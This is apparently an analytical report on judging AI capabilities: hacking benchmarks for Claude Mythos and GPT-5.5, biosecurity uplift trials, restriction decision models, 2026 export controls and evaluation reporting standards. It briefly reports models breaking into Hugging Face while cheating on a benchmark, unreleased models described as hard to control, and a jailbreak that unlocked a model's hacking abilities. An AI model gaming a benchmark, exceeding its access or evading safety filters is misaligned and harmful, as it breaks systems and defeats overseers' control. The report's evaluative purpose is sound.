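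AISLE encouraged this reading to some extent. Fort concluded that "discovery-grade" abilities were already "broadly accessible", although the test began after someone else had made the discovery. AISLE addressed this gap in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which describes a simple program that ran small models over the complete core code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The program detected the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly and found new bugs that the software's maintainers confirmed. This is real evidence that small models can discover flaws, though according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. A scanner like this also needs a good way to sort real flaws from false alarms, because the small models had often flagged repaired code.

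### Searching with less help

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models with less guidance. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers the same two flaws and five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with eight attempts each. Given the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, no model produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, getting the flaw partly right in two attempts.

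The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained at least part of each flaw in all eight attempts, though they almost never fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. For that flaw, Semgrep had removed about 96% of the text, leaving a 179-line function from a 4,461-line file. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says the models "still mostly failed" when given only the function, which understates how well they did. People on both sides of the dispute exaggerated what their preferred tests showed.

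David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a similar experiment at University College London with six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave three models the right file and three attempts at each flaw. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded, five of them by GPT-5.5, which found the FreeBSD flaw every time. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper's results for "Claude Opus 4.7" carry the identifier of a snapshot dated May 2025. If the identifier is right, those results describe a much older model.

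Neither team ran Mythos, so their results don't show how often it would have succeeded under the same conditions. Eight failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per attempt, and the testers used simple setups, so part of the shortfall may be an elicitation gap. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that, with a more complex harness, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, that is the price of a successful search, and the researchers already knew there was a flaw to find.

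Most of the people producing evidence had something to gain. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful one. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model, and Semgrep's recommendation to combine models with conventional scanning suits its products. These interests don't make the results wrong. Readers could check AISLE's and Semgrep's conclusions because AISLE published its full transcripts and Semgrep published the score for every attempt, but they couldn't check most of Anthropic's findings.

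### Why GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had Mythos attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task estimated to take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

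AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This gave the sceptics a good argument that Mythos was not too dangerous to release, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public without a catastrophe.

AISI first tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, while the Glasswing partners had a newer, stronger version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. People who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos were right about the version AISI tested first. Because both versions had the same product name, the difference was easy to miss, as it was with ChatGPT's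 voice mode.

Ten attempts are too few to establish a lead, though. The Wilson interval is 31% to 83% for six successes in ten attempts, and 11% to 60% for three. AISI's shorter tasks couldn't separate the models either, because both scored close to the maximum, which could hide even a large difference on harder tasks. Mythos solved the six longest of these tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too when AISI lifted the limit on how much text it could process.

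Another problem was that some older benchmarks tested a skill other than exploitation. A model can do well on CyberGym, for example, by making a program crash, but *ExploitBench* (2026) argues that triggering a flaw and exploiting it are "fundamentally different tasks". New benchmarks released in May measured exploitation directly and left models plenty of room to improve.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave models 898 known flaws and two hours to exploit each one:

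| Model | Working exploits | Of these, in the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 |

Mythos succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, which supports Anthropic's claim of a leap over its earlier models. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model ran in its maker's harness. The benchmark's standard software defences were turned off, and success rates fell substantially when they were on. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but academic researchers designed the benchmark.

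The gap was far bigger on ExploitBench, which covers flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos reached the highest level of control on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two. So Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the kind of software.

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. The newer version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached that level around November instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting vulnerabilities but didn't extend that conclusion to finding them, because most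 of the benchmarks measure exploitation.

### A better model or a bigger search?

The most impressive evidence on finding vulnerabilities came from Firefox. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

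The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of problems from a Mythos scan in May, but the report contained only five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but stressed that AI tools in general had become far better than traditional ones at finding flaws.

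Neither result is a clean comparison. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so many of the easier bugs were gone before Mythos searched the code. Someone else ran the scan for Stenberg, who didn't know how much computing it had used. Anthropic's figures for Firefox also don't include how much effort went into each search.

The same uncertainty applies to industry-wide figures. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so companies were searching much harder than before. Because the new model and the extra searching came at the same time, the data can't separate their effects, a problem called *confounding*. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000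 spent, a company that raises its budget from $10,000 to $100,000 could find up to 100 flaws instead of 10 without a better model.

There is some evidence that Mythos was better at finding possible flaws. XBOW, a security company with early access, reported that it was "substantially better than prior models" at this, especially when it could read the source code. That result comes from XBOW's own benchmark, and Epoch couldn't confirm further details. XBOW also thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes.

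Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding security flaws but that earlier models had been too, so its advantage on a fixed budget was unclear. Epoch thought the practical gains probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

### What has happened since June?

Later evidence from curl makes Stenberg's result harder to interpret. Both Epoch AI and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* had suggested that Mythos found so little partly because there was little left to find. But *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them credited to AISLE. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release was due to fix another 22, one of them "rather significant". Many of these flaws were probably already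 in the code when Mythos scanned it, which would mean the scan missed them. That counts against the scan, but a single search of unknown size doesn't show what Mythos would find with more attempts.

Another search of curl in June had a similar yield to the Mythos scan, which had found about 20 bugs and one vulnerability. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. At the time, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

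In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, though the service exaggerated how serious most of these problems were.

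Project Glasswing's records show a similar pattern. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated as high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public records nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws with both ratings available, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. This weakens Epoch's suggestion that Mythos was especially good at judging severity. It also contrasts with Anthropic's claim in April that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases.

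Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found 202 fixed flaws in the records, out of 26,153 findings. Human reviewers check findings before sending them to the people who can fix them, and most hadn't yet been sent, so the share fixed is not a success rate. The records were also inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as fixed.

The number of published vulnerabilities kept rising. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious ones from the same 21 organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos, but couldn't rule out that greater interest in finding bugs explained part of the increase. Attackers don't seem to have favoured the flaws that AI found. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found evidence that they had used 14 of these 1,061 flaws (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities, and called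 the impact so far "real but modest". Garrity's figures measure harm, and a very capable model may not cause much harm if its maker restricts access and defenders get to use it first.

Another company's models soon found and exploited vulnerabilities outside a simulation. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the models had combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. The break-in doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures for Mythos, but it makes the general claim from April much harder to dismiss as marketing.

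### Which questions did the checks settle?

The outside checks answered the question about exploitation more clearly, but only after several rounds of testing. AISI's first evaluation showed that Mythos could complete a long attack on an undefended network. GPT-5.5 then got similar results, which raised doubts about whether this was exceptional. The harder benchmarks and the retest of the newer version removed most of those doubts, and Epoch's index gave a rough estimate of the size of the advance. It is still unclear how far ahead of GPT-5.5 Mythos was, or how either would do against active defenders.

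AISLE's first test showed that cheap models could recognise one of the flaws, and Semgrep's test showed how much that depended on being given the right function. AISLE's later scan and Code-Augur then showed that cheaper models could find some of the same flaws without that help. None of this established how many more real flaws Mythos finds than an older model for the same money. To find out, both models would have to search the same code with equal budgets, and the maintainers would then have to judge every report without knowing which model had written it.

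## What goes wrong when ability is misjudged?

Outside testers needed about two months to understand Claude Mythos's hacking ability reasonably well, but Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model before any of their tests existed. Companies and governments often have to act on an uncertain estimate of what a model can do. A wrong estimate does most of its damage when it leads them to a different decision than an accurate one would have.

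### When a wrong estimate changes the decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a model that may have a dangerous ability. Restricting a harmless model costs 1 unit, for example in lost business and research. Leaving a dangerous model unguarded costs 20. To keep things simple, the other two outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × 20. Restriction is cheaper when

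*p* > 1/(1 + 20) = 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

If officials put the probability at 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 units from restricting the model and 2.0 from leaving it alone, so they should restrict it. Then they see a viral post in which the model bungles a related task, and they lower their estimate to 3%. The expected loss now seems to be 0.97 units from restricting the model and only 0.6 from leaving it alone, so they drop the restriction. If 10% was the better estimate, dropping the restriction raised the expected loss by 1.1 units.

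A drop from 10% to 3% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.28. If a model without the ability would always fail the task in the post, a model with the ability would have to fail it only 28% of the time, and few anecdotes are that informative. If the setup was so poor that even a capable model would fail 90% of the time, the estimate should drop only to about 9%, and restriction would still be the better choice.

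The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose 3% is the better estimate, but a polished demonstration that leaves out the human help pushes it up to 10%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. Officials then restrict a model they should have left alone, which adds 0.37 units to the expected cost. That is about a third of the cost of the other mistake, but only because the example treats an unguarded danger as 20 times worse than an unneeded restriction. Other costs give other thresholds:

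| Cost of an unguarded danger (unneeded restriction = 1) | Threshold | Best choice at 10% | Best choice at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 20 | 4.8% | Restrict | Leave alone |
| 100 | 1.0% | Restrict | Restrict |

A shift between 10% and 3% changes the decision only if the danger is between 9 and about 32 times as harmful as the restriction. Outside that range, the dispute over the anecdote doesn't affect what the government should do. People who agree about a model's ability can also disagree about restricting it, because they weigh the harms differently.

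Restrictions also rarely work perfectly. If this one prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9%. And a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody uses to cause harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* therefore treats estimating risk from test results as a separate step that draws on historical cases and expert judgement.

### A test result that came years early

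In a well-documented case from biosecurity, experts underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

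The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. On those figures, the difference is at least 1,200 expected deaths (1.2% of 100,000).

Most participants didn't expect AI to do that well on the test until after 2030. But when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A government relying on the forecasts would have planned to have its safeguards ready about five years too late.

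The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out one dangerous procedure, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, and forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimates to match once the test result came in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, taken after o3 had matched virologists on the test. The median risk estimate was again 0.3%. The later survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly broader definition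 of disaster, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that the high test score worried forecasters less than the first survey had implied it would.

### High scores and few successes

There was good reason to be cautious about the score, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be little help to a beginner who has to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, while the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless tasks that stood in for more dangerous work.

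Four of the 77 people with access to AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without. People in the same field had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners.

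*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The study's 57 novices worked on biology problems entirely at a computer, and those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI scored higher than the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the paper calls "ample time", and the study was only partly randomised.

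Together with o3's test result, which comes from METR (2026), the two studies show how much the apparent danger of 2025 models depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A model answers written questions alone | o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities |
| Novices solve problems at a computer | 4.2 times as accurate with AI as without it |
| Novices work in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without it |

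Too few people finished for the trial to show much about AI's effect on completion, so the last row doesn't mean that AI was no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also got further through most of the tasks. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

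The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial, and its members might welcome a reassuring result. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Using the models also changed what people thought of them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it, who had no chance to test their belief, became more convinced that it would have helped.

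### Why the beginners failed

People drew opposite lessons from the trial. Some thought beginners had failed because they lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach, so better models might not change much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, so the result could stop being reassuring once the next models were released.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) what they and other researchers had found in the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

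But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice about which to use, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

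The 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so we can't conclude that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with better advice. But the finding weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will stop beginners from being tempted to try, or from succeeding, whichever model they use. Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected only 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts came before the new analysis and may be too low. Still, better advice doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory, and only another trial with current models could measure how often it leads to success.

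### The cost of trusting a model too much

The beginners who followed bad advice lost time in a supervised laboratory, but misplaced trust has done more harm elsewhere. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited fake court decisions from ChatGPT. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could generate fake cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

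Schwartz's mistake is an everyday example of the decision model. Looking up each case would have taken minutes, while citing a fake one led to a fine and public embarrassment. It therefore makes sense to check even if the AI model is nearly always right. If citing a fake case is 100 times as bad as spending the time to check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fake is above 1%.

Overrating a safeguard can be more dangerous than overrating a chatbot. A company that releases a powerful model behind a filter is relying on the claim that the filter reliably recognises dangerous requests. If that claim is wrong, the company may have released a model it would otherwise have held back.

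### Models that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can also underestimate AI because they haven't seen the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

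Outsiders can't check most of this, and the report doesn't estimate the size of the gap. But some of what unreleased models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. These examples show that a gap exists, but not how large it is in other kinds of work.

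An estimate of AI risk based only on the most capable public models may therefore be too low, even if the tests behind it were sound. Restricting public releases would also leave some of the risk. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting public access alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a benchmark test.

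### The restrictions of June 2026

Judgements about a model's ability can now have immediate legal effects. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

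The dispute was largely about a safeguard that Anthropic said constrained Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding" and said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

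Both descriptions could be accurate. The jailbreak could be real even if it rarely works, applies to few kinds of request, and gives attackers little that other models don't. Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with the government, so outsiders have little information to judge by. Acting on weak evidence could have been reasonable if officials thought the possible harm was large enough. But if the jailbreak gave attackers little of value, the order did a lot of harm for little benefit.

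Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the procedure itself, calling the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. That is a strong objection to how the government decided, but it doesn't show that the model was safe. A threshold published in advance would have let Anthropic test for the problem before release and let others judge whether the order was consistent.

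To restore access, Anthropic trained new filters that it said would block the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9% of the time, and a federal testing centre stress-tested them, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic expected the filters to flag more harmless coding and debugging requests as well. At a 99.9% block rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent, unless the company noticed and cut them off.

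The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Four months later, the administration still hadn't published its framework for such decisions. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published in Lawfare, that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Developers therefore can't know in advance what evidence would lead the government to impose or lift a restriction.

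### Should governments wait for better evidence?

The International AI Safety Report, a research review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared for a harm they can no longer prevent.

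METR observes that almost everyone agrees in theory that AI policy should be based on evidence. People disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The novice trial supports waiting. In mid-2025, a government could have consulted experts and written rules on the assumption that about a quarter of beginners with AI would succeed, which was five times the rate in the trial. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Early rules also harm people who are easy to overlook, such as scientists whose harmless questions a filter blocks.

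Others, including Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), argue that demanding strong evidence favours delay. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence regulators would need, including access to internal models. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks. This proposal is more persuasive than a general call to act early, because the information is useful even if a feared ability turns out not to exist.

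Good evidence is slow to arrive. The novice trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR's post by a researcher who helped run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Benchmarks are faster, and a low score used to be a convenient way to rule out some dangers. But models now beat experts on most of the biology tests, and Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of their tasks no longer provide useful information. The harder tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on those.

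A government can also restrict a model temporarily while researchers study it. Suppose that the costs of 1 and 20 build up evenly over a year, and that a three-month study would settle whether the model has the dangerous ability. Leaving out the price of the study, the expected costs are:

| Policy | If the probability is 10% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict all year without a study | 0.90 | 0.97 |
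| Leave alone all year without a study | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Restrict during the study, then follow the result | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Leave alone during the study, then follow the result | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In this example, either policy with a study leads to a smaller loss than either policy without one, and the 4.8% threshold determines only what to do until the results arrive. Real studies are less conclusive, as the novice trial's wide confidence interval shows, so the benefit of a study would be smaller.

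METR similarly proposes running large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. It also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build. Companies can then use testing and customer feedback to improve the safeguards and block fewer harmless requests.

This plan works only if a release is reversible. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards when a trial reveals a problem, but no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The full 2.00 or 0.60 in the table would apply to an open-weight model left alone during the study, because a bad result would come too late to change anything. METR accepts that its proposal also fails if a few months of exposure could do intolerable harm.

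## What should evaluators report so that others can check?

Outsiders couldn't judge the export controls of June 2026 because nobody had published the tests behind them. Most disputed claims about AI don't rest on secret tests, but readers often can't check those either, because the testers left out details they could have reported.

### A vague claim made complete

To check the claim that "language models fail at clinical diagnosis", readers need more than the model, the setup and the human baseline. A complete version would also give intervals and the results of a stronger model, like this (the models, the study and every figure are invented):

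> Between 5 and 9 October 2026, researchers gave two models from one company 200 unpublished written cases from family medicine. Alder Mini (snapshot of 14 August 2026) runs the company's free chatbot and had no reasoning mode or tools. Alder Max (snapshot of 30 September 2026), the company's strongest public model, was set to high reasoning effort and had web search. Both received the same prompt through the developer interface and answered each case five times. Two doctors, who didn't know where each answer came from, judged whether its first diagnosis was correct. Alder Mini was right in 54% of trials (95% interval 48% to 60%) and Alder Max in 81% (76% to 86%). Forty family doctors, with ten minutes per case and no web search, were right 66% of the time (60% to 72%). The team registered its analysis plan on 1 September and published every answer.

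The main result still fits in one sentence of an abstract: "On written cases, a free chatbot's model did worse than family doctors, and the same company's best model did better." This sentence is nearly as short as the vague claim but leads to a different conclusion.

Readers can also see the study's weaknesses. Alder Max differed from Alder Mini in reasoning mode and web access as well as tier, so the study can't show which of these produced the lead. Alder Max could search the web and the doctors couldn't, so the comparison between them wasn't equal. Written cases also leave out the work of getting a patient to describe the right symptoms.

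### Which errors would each standard expose?

Five recent documents or systems deal with what evaluators should report, and each suits a different kind of test.

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for the most common type of study, in which researchers test an existing model on a practical task. Medicine already has standards for clinical trials, diagnostic tests and prediction models, including TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 subitems. None of these standards covers this type of study. VERSIO-AI concentrates on the model and its configuration, and authors can use it alone or with another standard. Version 1.2 is a candidate that Gringras and Salahshoor opened to public comment.

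*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for the reports that companies publish about dangerous abilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks companies to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which safeguards were active, how many runs the testers did, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Without the information on safeguards, readers could misjudge a model that scores low only because its safeguards make it refuse. Such a model could be far more dangerous once someone finds a jailbreak.

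STREAM also requires companies to explain how they built and scored a test. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Anyone who compared the score with older multiple-choice results would be comparing two different tests.

The US standards agency's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is for automated benchmarks, which a computer runs and marks. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* lists quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims among the draft's advice on reporting. The draft treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

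The comment period for AI 800-2 ended on 31 March 2026, but it still seems to be a draft. NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. The list did include a new draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies of how much AI helps people with a task, like the laboratory trial with beginners. NIST is accepting comments on the new draft until 22 February 2027.

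*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It advises them to run several trials per question, keep full logs, and record the exact model, the settings and the company serving the model. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

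The network also recommends splitting the questions into three groups: two to five for exploring, 70–80% of the full set for improving the setup, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. This leaves few questions for the published score. On a 100-question benchmark, the score might be based on 25 questions, and a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

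*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results from leaderboards and other databases and shows what information is missing. For each result, readers can see whether the settings needed to repeat it are available, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported it, and whether other reports used a different setup. The software has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language one for policymakers.

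| Standard | Main use | An error it would help expose |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Academic studies of existing models | A paper tests "ChatGPT" without saying which version or whether reasoning was on |
| STREAM | Company reports on dangerous abilities | A reassuring score comes from a model that was refusing to answer |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Ten failures become a claim that a model can't reach the answer |
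| International network's document | Tests by outside evaluators | A harness looks good because the team tuned it on the test questions |
| Evaluation Cards | Comparing published scores | A chart puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside scores from a less helpful harness |

### Accuracy on which questions?

A benchmark score can be used to estimate two things, and NIST AI 800-3 explains why they need different margins of error. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* as how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions they represent.

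Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always gets 60 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. On average, it scores 70%. If the evaluators run each question once, luck on the 20 uncertain questions will move the score a little. If they want to know how well the model answers similar questions, the choice of questions is a second source of luck, because a different 100 might have included more that the model always gets wrong.

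For *n* questions with *k* trials each, the two standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √( *W* / (*nk*) )

generalized accuracy: √( (*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n* )

*W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, which is 0.05 in this example. *B* is the variance between questions in the model's success rate, which is 0.16. Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives these 95% margins:

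| Test | Margin for these questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 trial each | ±4.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| 100 questions, 10 trials each | ±1.4 points | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 trial each | ±1.4 points | ±2.8 points |

Running each question ten times makes the score on this benchmark much more precise but barely improves the estimate for the wider set of questions. Using the same 1,000 runs on new questions improves that estimate far more, but requires writing those questions. The last column is also valid only if the questions are a random sample of the wider set, and neither margin accounts for the difference between exam questions and real work.

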